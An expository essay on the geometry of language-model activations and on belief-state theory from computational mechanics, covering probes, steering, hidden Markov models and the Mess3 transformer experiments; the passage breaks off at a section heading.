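# The Geometry of Internal Representations in Language Models and Whether a Theory of Deep Learning Can Explain It

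## Shapes inside a language model and the questions they raise

The representation geometry of a language model is the set of distances, angles, dimensions and shapes that its internal activity forms. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit a large body of text. As the trained model runs, it computes a list of numbers at every layer for every position in the text. Each list marks a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Engineers do not choose where the points go, but points for related words tend to fall into regular patterns.

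Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the internal representations of the twelve months lie in calendar order around a circle in the openly available models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) report that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in the smallest version of GPT-2. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a toy model on artificial sequences, and its internal representations formed a fractal that theory had predicted.

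### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model stores one vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and its first step is to look up the vector for each token in the text. The number *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

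A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The attention block moves information between positions. It gives every position up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing to one, applies a learned linear map to the vectors at those positions, and takes the weighted sum. Several such "heads" run side by side, and the model adds up their results. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there:

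h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. This running vector is called the residual stream, a term that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made standard. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and information stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position, and many authors call it a representation.

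After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

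Attention mixes in information from earlier words, so the vector at a given position soon contains more than the identity of its own token. In the question "What month is six months after August?", the vector at "August" can contain the month, while the vector at the final position must eventually contain the answer. A shape is therefore specific to a layer and a position, and a circle at "August" does not guarantee a circle at the end of the question.

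### Distance, angle and dimension

The individual numbers in an activation mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles, which is a good reason to study geometry instead of coordinates.

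Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three numbers, with these activations for the four seasons:

| Season | Activation |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0, 5) |
| Spring | (0, 1, 5) |
| Summer | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Autumn | (0, −1, 5) |

The distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Winter and spring are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and winter and summer are 2 apart, so neighbouring seasons are closer together than opposite ones.

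Cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between two vectors, is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Winter and spring score 0.96, and winter and summer score 0.92. All four seasons look nearly identical by this measure because they share a large third number. Subtracting the average of the four points, (0, 0, 5), changes these scores to 0 and −1 and makes the arrangement visible. Subtracting an average can therefore change what a similarity score seems to show.

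"Dimension" has several senses in this example. The stream has three dimensions. After the subtraction, the four points lie in a two-dimensional subspace (a plane through the origin). The circle through them is one-dimensional, because a single number, the angle, specifies each point on it. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold. But a square fits the four points equally well, and we can't tell from the data what, if anything, lies between spring and summer.

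### Tools for finding and testing shapes

A linear probe is a linear map that a researcher fits to read a known quantity out of activations. Given activations *a* with labels *y*, the researcher looks for a matrix *W* and an offset *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *y*, then checks the fit on held-out examples. The labels can be grammatical categories or sentence lengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of probing research on these and other properties between 2016 and 2019. The labels can also be points on a shape. To look for a circle of months, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe with two outputs, whose targets for month number *m* were cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12).

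Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two or three directions makes their shape visible. For the four seasons, PCA would recover the plane and drop the third coordinate, which never varies. Barez and colleagues trace its use on language networks back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the path of a small network's hidden activity as the network processed a sentence word by word.

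PCA pictures depend on which components a researcher plots. The circles that Engels and colleagues found usually show up best in the second and third components, because the first mostly tracks how strongly the concept is active. The circles of days and months in Mistral 7B look flat and round from above, but Modell and colleagues viewed them from the side and found that they weave up and down through a third dimension.

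A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of dictionary entries used. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable concept. Curved shapes fit this scheme awkwardly because one curve may need many entries. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a curve of words that rhyme loosely with "-ore", for which the dictionary has scattered entries such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'". Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping dictionary entries that point in similar directions and examining each group as a whole, which led them to their circles.

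Probes, PCA and sparse autoencoders describe activations without changing them. In steering, researchers change the activations while the model runs, with the weights fixed, to see whether the output changes. They commonly average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of texts, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early version that used a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate", to shift the sentiment of a model's text. In patching, a closely related method, researchers copy an activation, or the part of it within some subspace, from one run of the model into another.

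### Presence, origin and use

Discussions of these shapes often conflate the claim that a shape is present in the activations with claims about why training produced it and whether the model uses it to compute its answers. For example, the introduction to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) states that language models place the days of the week on a circle and "solve this modular arithmetic problem by rotating it". There is strong evidence that the circle is present, but direct tests on one model, published two months earlier, had provided evidence against the claim that models use it this way.

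Whether a shape is present in a model's activations can be measured. For the curve of years, Modell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that concerned the year. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, measured each year's distance from 1900 along these links, and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank correlation was above 0.99 (1 would be perfect agreement), which is very strong evidence that the years lie in order along the curve.

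The seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, but the smooth ring in many illustrations is a line that researchers drew through seven groups of points. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B the phrases "very early on" and "very late on" shift a weekday's activation towards the previous or the next day, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* with explicit clock times, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts never exceeded 6.3 degrees, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved the points by a similar amount. Neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, too, the activations formed seven clusters with empty stretches between them.

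Evidence about where a shape comes from has to connect it to the training data or the training process. The most convincing evidence is a calculation that predicts the shape without using the trained model. Shai and colleagues could do this for their fractal because they had written the process that generated the data. Nobody has such a process for natural text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the circle of months from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

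*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that during the training of the language model OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months forms long before the model can step through them. This makes it hard to argue that the need to do calendar arithmetic created the circle of months, though it might have refined the circle later.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's representations to show that the model uses a shape found in them, because seeing the shape is not enough. GPT-2 has circles for the days and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would average 7 and 12. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) observed that early probing researchers had largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe can find.

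Later experiments support the worry that what a probe can recover may differ from what a model uses. In small transformers that match brackets, a probe can recover three quantities, including the nesting depth and which open bracket must close next. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the directions for nesting depth had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that must close next ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Patching activations in the middle layers changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A probe's failure to recover something is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

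The circle of months is a harder case, because interventions on it do change the answer. Engels and colleagues took the activation at the day or month in a calendar question, moved it to the position of a different day or month on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the output almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from another question. The models evidently use the information in the circle.

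A model can represent the months in a circle without adding six months by moving halfway round it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14, as it does for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. Patching mid-layer activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Patching from the month question into an addition prompt made it produce the unconverted sum, 14, or sometimes 114, and these two answers together made up over 60 percent of cases. The addition takes place at layer 18, at the final position of the prompt, where probes could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

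These results are compatible if we distinguish two senses in which a model can "use" the circle. A model can identify the month from a point on the circle, as it could from any twelve distinguishable points, without its arithmetic depending on the points forming a circle. Showing that the arithmetic does depend on the circle requires an intervention whose predicted effect would differ if the same points were arranged in another pattern. Feucht and colleagues tested one model on questions that count forwards, so other models, or questions that count backwards such as "What month is four months before July?", may work differently.

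## Belief states and what an optimal predictor must keep track of

Shai and colleagues predicted their fractal by working out what an ideal reader would know after each possible text. An ideal reader knows the exact rules of the process that generates the text but cannot see what state the process is in.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each move. One square matrix T(x) for each token x is enough to describe it. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits x and moves to state *j*. If we add the matrices for all tokens, every row of the result sums to one, because the process always emits some token and moves to some state.

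One of the examples in Shai and colleagues is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its output might run 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. It has three states: S0 (about to emit the fixed 0), S1 (about to emit the fixed 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit). With the states in that order, the matrices are:

T(0) = [0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0]

T(1) = [0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 0]

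The bars separate rows. The first row of T(0), for example, means that from S0 the process always emits 0 and moves to S1.

Now suppose someone who knows these matrices starts reading at an unknown point in the sequence. The reader's belief state, written η, is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Before any token arrives it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), since the process spends a third of its time in each state. When token x arrives, the belief changes to

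η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Each entry of ηT(x) is the probability of both seeing x and ending up in a particular state. The entries sum to the probability the reader gave x beforehand, so dividing by that sum is Bayes' rule. If the first token is 0, ηT(0) is (1/6, 1/3, 0), which sums to 1/2, and the new belief is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If a 1 follows, the product is (0, 0, 2/3) and the belief becomes (0, 0, 1), so the reader knows that a random bit comes next.

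With three hidden states, the set of all possible beliefs is a triangle, the simplest interesting case of a probability simplex. Its corners stand for certainty about one state, and the starting belief is at its centre. Only seven points of the triangle are ever reached in this process:

| Tokens read | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Chance next token is 0 | Chance token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
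| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

After at most three tokens, the reader is certain of the state, and from then on its belief moves from corner to corner of the simplex. The mixed-state presentation of the process is the set of reachable beliefs, together with the moves between them and the probability of each move.

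### What a belief state is not

The rows for no tokens, 10 and 01 have the same 50/50 next-token prediction but different belief states. After 01, the next token is the random bit and the one after it is always the fixed 0. After 10, the process is equally likely to be in S0 or S1. From S0 it emits 0 and then 1. From S1 it emits 1 and then a random bit, which is 0 half the time. The chance of a 0 two steps ahead is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A belief state fixes the probabilities of every continuation of any length, not just the next token.

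A belief state is also different from a state of the generator. The generator is always in one of three states and needs no memory beyond that, while its reader passes through seven belief states. In an interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Paul Riechers, one of the physicists behind this work, compares the generator to a mouse and the reader to a fox. The mouse can run about by a simple rule. The fox gains little from being able to run like a mouse, because it has to infer what this mouse will do next from what it has seen.

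The word "belief" is also a technical term here, and refers only to probabilities over the hidden state of the source. The belief state (1/2, 1/2, 0) can be computed from the two matrices, and it correctly summarizes the text "10" whether or not anyone holds an opinion about it. It has no direct bearing on whether a model "believes" some statement in the text to be true.

### Why the next token is not enough

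A large class of predictors needs this extra information even to predict one token at a time, as language models learn to do. Suppose a predictor carries a memory state from token to token, computes each new state from the old state and the new token alone, and always gives the best possible next-token prediction. Then its state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved a version of this result for discrete data in *Computational Mechanics*, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) extended it to much more general data in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*.

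In the Zero-One-Random process, 01 and 10 call for the same next-token prediction, but a predictor that uses one memory state for both can go wrong one token later. If the next token is 1, the predictor makes the same update in both cases, so it must again make the same prediction for both. But after 011 the next token is certain to be 0, while after 101 it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so at least one of the predictions must be wrong. More generally, if two pasts imply different probabilities for any future, then after some continuation they will imply different probabilities for the next token.

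The condition about memory holds for recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state forward. But a transformer can access earlier positions through attention, so it could in principle recover a discarded distinction when it becomes useful. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and they test the hypothesis that the information will be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

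Real networks also have limited precision, so they cannot store exact probabilities. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) studies how much this matters when the source is a known HMM in which every move between hidden states is possible. In one example, an alarm has two hidden regimes, each of which persists with probability 4/5 at each step. The alarm sounds 10 percent of the time in the quiet regime and 90 percent of the time in the noisy one. A predictor that starts at 50/50 and observes one alarm should assign probability 0.74 to the noisy regime at the next step. If the predictor rounds this figure, the error fades, because later observations gradually reduce the influence of old beliefs. About log(1/ε) bits of memory are enough to answer any question about the future to accuracy ε, however far ahead.

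Generating a sequence takes more memory. Feng and Meng show that a model that feeds its own samples back into its state can need on the order of log(T/ε) bits to keep the total error over T tokens below ε, because small errors add up across steps. They also give a simple case in which storing the current answer is not enough to compute the next one. The number of ones among the last *n* bits takes only about log₂ *n* bits to store, but a memory that holds only this count can't be updated, because each update has to subtract the bit that is leaving the window.

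### How a small generator produces a fractal

The Zero-One-Random process has few belief states because its current state and the token it emits together determine its next state. Generators with this property are called unifilar. Once the reader knows the current state, they can work out every later state from the tokens. In most HMMs, the same state and token can lead to different next states, so each token may bring new uncertainty, and the number of belief states is generally infinite. David Blackwell established this in the 1950s, as Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) recount in *Divergent Predictive States*.

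Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a generator with only two hidden states for which the reader's beliefs form a Cantor set, a classic fractal. In one version, the process emits *a* or *b* with equal probability at each step. If it emits *a*, it stays in state A if it was there, and moves from B to A with probability 2/3. If it emits *b*, the roles of A and B are reversed. Let *p* be the probability the reader assigns to state A. Reading *a* changes *p* to 2/3 + *p*/3, and reading *b* changes it to *p*/3.

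After one token, *p* is in the top or bottom third of the range from 0 to 1, wherever it started. The next token shrinks both of these thirds to fit inside the top or bottom third, so after two tokens the middle of each is empty too. A reader who starts at 1/2 is at 1/6 or 5/6 after one token, and at 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 or 17/18 after two. As the text grows, the possible beliefs approach a set made of two copies of itself, each a third of the size. Its fractal dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, between that of isolated points (0) and a line (1).

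With three hidden states, the same thing happens inside a triangle. Each token has its own update rule, which maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller region within it. A second token puts smaller copies of these regions inside each of them, and every later token repeats this at a smaller scale. If three tokens each move the belief halfway towards a different corner, the result is the Sierpinski triangle. In Mess3, the three-state process behind the fractal in Shai and colleagues' paper, the update rule involves a division that makes the shrinkage depend on the current belief, so the copies are bent and unequal.

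A process with three hidden states does not always produce a fractal. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, produces only seven points, and in other processes the smaller copies can overlap and fill one another's gaps. A picture of the fractal is also only part of the mixed-state presentation, because it shows where the beliefs lie but not which token leads from one to another, a distinction Riechers draws in the interview with Filan. A network could have the right points without computing the updates the way the formula does.

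### Causal states

So far the reader has needed to know the generator. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of chaos theory and information theory, defines similar states from the data alone. Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts in the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future.

One can build these groups in stages. The first stage groups pasts that imply the same probabilities for the next token. The second splits any group whose members imply different probabilities for the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. In the Zero-One-Random process, the first stage leaves 01 and 10 together and the second separates them.

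Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does. Any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well differs only by splitting causal states into smaller pieces (apart from pasts with zero probability). The causal states therefore need the least memory of any such grouping, where memory is the average information, in bits, needed to specify the current state. No other grouping achieves this minimum, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the Zero-One-Random process. The result assumes that the predictor must predict futures of every length. A predictor that only had to predict the next token once, without updating, could use less memory.

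This proof concerns pasts that extend back indefinitely, so a reader of the Zero-One-Random process would already know the state, and only the three corners count as causal states. The other four beliefs are transient, meaning that they occur while the reader is still working out the state and never return. Language models begin each text with no context, so the transient beliefs matter to them too. This is one reason Riechers considers the full belief update more relevant to neural networks than the machine made of causal states.

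"Causal" is an unfortunate word here because it can suggest a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Shalizi and Crutchfield deliberately use it in a weaker sense, to mean that one kind of event reliably leads to another. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prefer "predictive states" to avoid the confusion. They also list many independent reinventions of essentially the same idea since 1971, in philosophy, probability theory, physics and machine learning. These reinventions are some evidence that the idea is natural, but they have no bearing on whether neural networks use it.

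### Generalised HMMs and predictive vectors

Causal states are groups of pasts, but we need coordinates to say that two pasts are close together or that one lies between two others. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, obtain these coordinates from a generalised hidden Markov model. The model has one starting vector and a matrix for each token, and it calculates the probability of a text by the same multiplication as an ordinary HMM. Its vectors and matrices may have negative entries. The only requirements are that no text receives a negative probability and that the probabilities of all texts of a given length sum to one.

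The update rule is unchanged and produces a predictive vector, which in an ordinary HMM is the belief state. In the general case, the vector's entries need not be probabilities, although the predictions computed from it always are. Normalisation confines predictive vectors with *d* entries to *d* − 1 dimensions, just as beliefs over three states lie in a triangle.

If one past's vector in this space is the midpoint between two others, the probability it implies for any future is the average of the probabilities the other two imply. In the table above, the belief after 10 lies halfway between the beliefs after 11 and 00. The chance that the next token is 0 is therefore 1/2, the average of 1 and 0, and the chance that the token after it is 0 is 1/4, the average of 0 and 1/2.

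The more general definition can require far fewer dimensions. Riechers and colleagues describe a process called Bloch Walk that no HMM with finitely many states can generate, but whose predictive vectors fit in a plane and follow the mathematics of a single quantum bit. Another of their processes, Moon, has neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum description, but a three-dimensional generalised HMM generates it. A neural network can store such vectors without quantum hardware because its activations are lists of real numbers that may be negative.

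### Which generator's geometry?

Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, and a network is trained only on the data. If each HMM has its own belief geometry, it is unclear which geometry the theory predicts.

The two-state process with the Cantor set emits *a* and *b* with equal probability whatever its hidden state, so its output is a sequence of fair coin tosses. A generator with one state produces the same data, and its belief geometry is a single point. All the structure in the Cantor set comes from uncertainty about a hidden state that doesn't affect the output. The same is true of the perfect Sierpinski triangle if its three tokens are always equally likely.

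Shai and colleagues originally answered that we should expect transformers to learn the beliefs over a minimal HMM. This isn't quite sufficient because, as Jurgens and Crutchfield point out, HMMs in general have no canonical minimal form. Riechers and Elliott (2025) give a better answer using generalised HMMs in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*. We can make a table with a row for each past and a column for each future, where each entry is the probability of that future given that past. The table depends only on the data. The largest number of linearly independent rows, meaning rows where none is a weighted sum of the others, is the smallest dimension a generalised HMM of the process can have.

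For the fair coin, all rows are identical, so the dimension is 1 and the geometry is a point. For the Zero-One-Random process, the dimension is 3 and the triangle contains no redundancy. When a generator is larger than necessary, one can remove the directions in its belief space that don't affect the probability of any future sequence. The Cantor set then collapses to a point, which is the correct geometry. Riechers and Elliott also construct a standard minimal model, which is unique for a given ordering of the tokens. Two generators produce the same data exactly when they reduce to the same standard model.

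This procedure determines the geometry only up to an invertible linear map, because changing a minimal model's coordinates by such a map leaves all its predictions unchanged.

The data therefore determine the number of dimensions, which pasts map to the same point, and which points lie on a line between which others, but not absolute distances or angles. A linear probe can test such a prediction well because fitting it amounts to searching for the right change of coordinates.

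An optimal predictor must preserve the distinctions that matter for the future, but it may also keep redundant ones or encode distinctions nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts one of their test processes perfectly, even though its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. The claim that training leads networks to the minimal, linear arrangement is therefore a hypothesis that only experiments on trained networks can support.

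### If every data set has a generator

Another worry is that the theory is compatible with any result. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) state in *Transformers learn factored representations* that any distribution over sequences has a generalised HMM, and they present this generality as a strength. But it also means that a researcher who finds an odd shape in a network could always look for a generator to match it.

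An HMM can reproduce any distribution over texts if it has a separate hidden state for every possible text so far. But its reader then always knows the state, so the beliefs are the corners of a simplex with infinitely many corners, and the model merely records what the reader has read. Riechers and colleagues concede this in a footnote, writing that limiting the number of states is necessary for the theory "to remain nontrivial".

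The theory becomes testable when a researcher chooses a process with a small minimal dimension and calculates the geometry before training the network. The calculation predicts a definite position for each text, which the trained network may not match. For the Zero-One-Random process, a network that represented only next-token probabilities would place the texts 01 and 10 at the same point on a line. A network that represented beliefs would place 01 at a corner of a triangle and 10 on the opposite edge. Researchers can also calculate other rival geometries, such as the beliefs of a reader who uses only the last three tokens or, for processes made of several parts, a geometry with far more dimensions. A close fit to one geometry and a poor fit to its rivals would support that geometry in a way that no general theorem about the existence of generators could.

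This reply works only for known processes, so it does not cover natural language. Shai and colleagues also expect the full belief simplex for language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. The theory does not yet determine what the model would keep. Finding a shape in a large language model and then matching it to a suitable HMM is therefore much weaker evidence than the fractal was.

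## Whether small transformers represent belief states

Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process called Mess3, whose belief states they could calculate without examining a network. Mess3 has three hidden states, each paired with one of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter paired with the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The output tends to repeat one letter with occasional exceptions, so a reader who sees a different letter has to judge whether the state has changed.

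After a first A, the update rule from the previous section gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first number to about 0.97. The sequence AB gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and BA gives about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Each further letter splits the set of possible beliefs again, which produces the fractal.

### The Mess3 experiment

The transformer in this experiment had four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it read at most ten letters at a time. Shai and colleagues trained it for a million steps on sequences from Mess3, with next-token prediction as the only objective. They never gave it the matrices or the hidden states.

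They then ran all of the roughly 88,000 possible texts of up to ten letters through the trained network and recorded the final-layer activation for each. They used linear regression to fit a probe that predicts the calculated beliefs from these activations. The resulting picture closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means a typical error of 0.02 in a triangle with sides 1.41 long. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, but it can't fold the cloud or cut it into copies of itself, so the regression, with fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, could not have created the fractal on its own.

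Three controls address the worry that the result is an artefact:

- Shai and colleagues fitted the map on a random 20 percent of the data and checked it on the other 80 percent. The error was similar to that of the full fit.
- They kept the fractal but shuffled which text belonged to which point. The regression then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, the best guess when activations carry no information about the labels.
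- They repeated the regression at successive checkpoints. The picture began as a blur and sharpened gradually, and the error fell along with the prediction loss.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as many training steps. Prediction loss and probe error both kept falling, each roughly as a power law. But in one run of 100 million steps, the probe error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so training may bring it close to them before it moves to a nearby arrangement that it can express. A simple model of this idea reproduces the dip and plateau but does not match the measured curves quantitatively.

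The fractal found with Mess3 cannot by itself show that a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same relation holds between the other letters and their corresponding states. The three next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and the geometry of the beliefs is a linear copy of the geometry of those probabilities. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must carry this information to its output, though its appearance in a linear form is still a finding.

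### Distinctions that the next token does not need

The Random-Random-XOR process can show this. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An example is 011 110 000. The process has five hidden states, and a reader who starts at an unknown point can pass through 36 different belief states. Many of these belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. For example, a reader who knows they have just seen the first bit of a triple expects 0 or 1 next with equal probability, whatever the first bit was, but needs to remember that bit to predict the third.

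Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process, fitted the same kind of linear map, and measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the mapped activations. These distances matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the researchers fitted the map to them. But a linear map cannot separate states that have identical activations, so the network had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

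The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations from all layers. They had a good explanation for the final layer, which only has to produce next-token probabilities. It can lose a distinction that matters later, because later positions can retrieve that distinction by attending to earlier layers. The theory is less informative about the other layers. It implies that the information should be somewhere in the stack at each position, which is consistent with the regression failing on each layer separately but doesn't predict that it would.

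The argument also assumes a network that predicts close to optimally. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) describes a path-finding puzzle on star-shaped graphs where this assumption matters. Small nonlinear probes could recover only part of the path ahead from the first hidden state of a model trained only to predict forwards, but they recovered all of it from a model with a different training objective.

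### What a successful regression establishes

A belief state is a function of the text, and activations carry information about the text, so a probe might build the belief itself out of a record of recent tokens. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input, which makes its accuracy uninformative without a baseline. One common baseline is a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to the inputs and fit the same kind of probe to them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

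selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The shuffled fractal is a control of this type. It rules out a probe that could fit any labels, but not one that infers the belief states itself, because shuffling destroys every relation between text and label, including the simple ones. A stricter baseline would give the probe the recent tokens without anything the transformer learned in training.

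Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, ran such baselines on two-layer transformers trained on a process with four hidden states and six tokens. The process came in three versions, in which the tokens revealed the state easily, moderately or hardly at all. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well, with R² values of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. X then fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained transformer and to a plain list of the last four tokens. The table gives the average divergence between recovered and true beliefs, where lower is better:

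| Version | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference. Even random attention mixes information from recent tokens, and in these processes a weighted sum of recent tokens probably approximates the belief state.

This is a serious warning about probes, but it is weaker evidence about what transformers learn, because X stopped training once a model's loss came within 0.02 nats of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Given the emission probabilities in the hard version, a model that knew the hidden state would have a loss only about 0.019 nats lower than one that knew only the overall token frequencies. The hard-version models finished 0.019 nats above the optimum, so they had probably learned little beyond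 those frequencies. In Farrugia-Roberts's networks, by contrast, the geometry kept getting more refined for millions of steps.

The same regression fits untrained networks much worse on some other processes. Riechers and colleagues found a poor fit when they applied it to randomly initialised networks on Mess3, so the geometry does come from training in that case. Whether an untrained network can pass the test seems to depend on the process, so researchers need to check it for each one.

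None of these controls shows that a network uses the beliefs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls a quantity weakly decodable if a probe works on new data from the same source, and strongly decodable if the probe still works after researchers alter the inputs in ways that change the quantity. The quantity is steerable if shifting the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The Mess3 regression does well on both kinds of decodability because it covered every text of up to ten letters, so any altered text within that length was already included. Shai and colleagues did not test steerability, and they say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

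The second can hold without the third. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a belief could still be decoded from a model's upper layers even though replacing it there no longer changed the model's recommendations. A later section covers such tests in pretrained language models.

X intervened on the small transformers by replacing the activation at one position with an activation from another sequence. In the easy version, the output changed by 0.236 nats when the replacement came from a different recovered state, but by only 0.009 nats when it came from the same one. The gap was smaller in the medium version and almost vanished in the hard one. However, if X numbers layers in the usual way, it made the swap at the output of the last layer, where any change feeds directly into the prediction. The result therefore links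 the clusters of activations to different predictions, but it doesn't show whether the network computes later beliefs from earlier ones.

### How attention approximates the belief update

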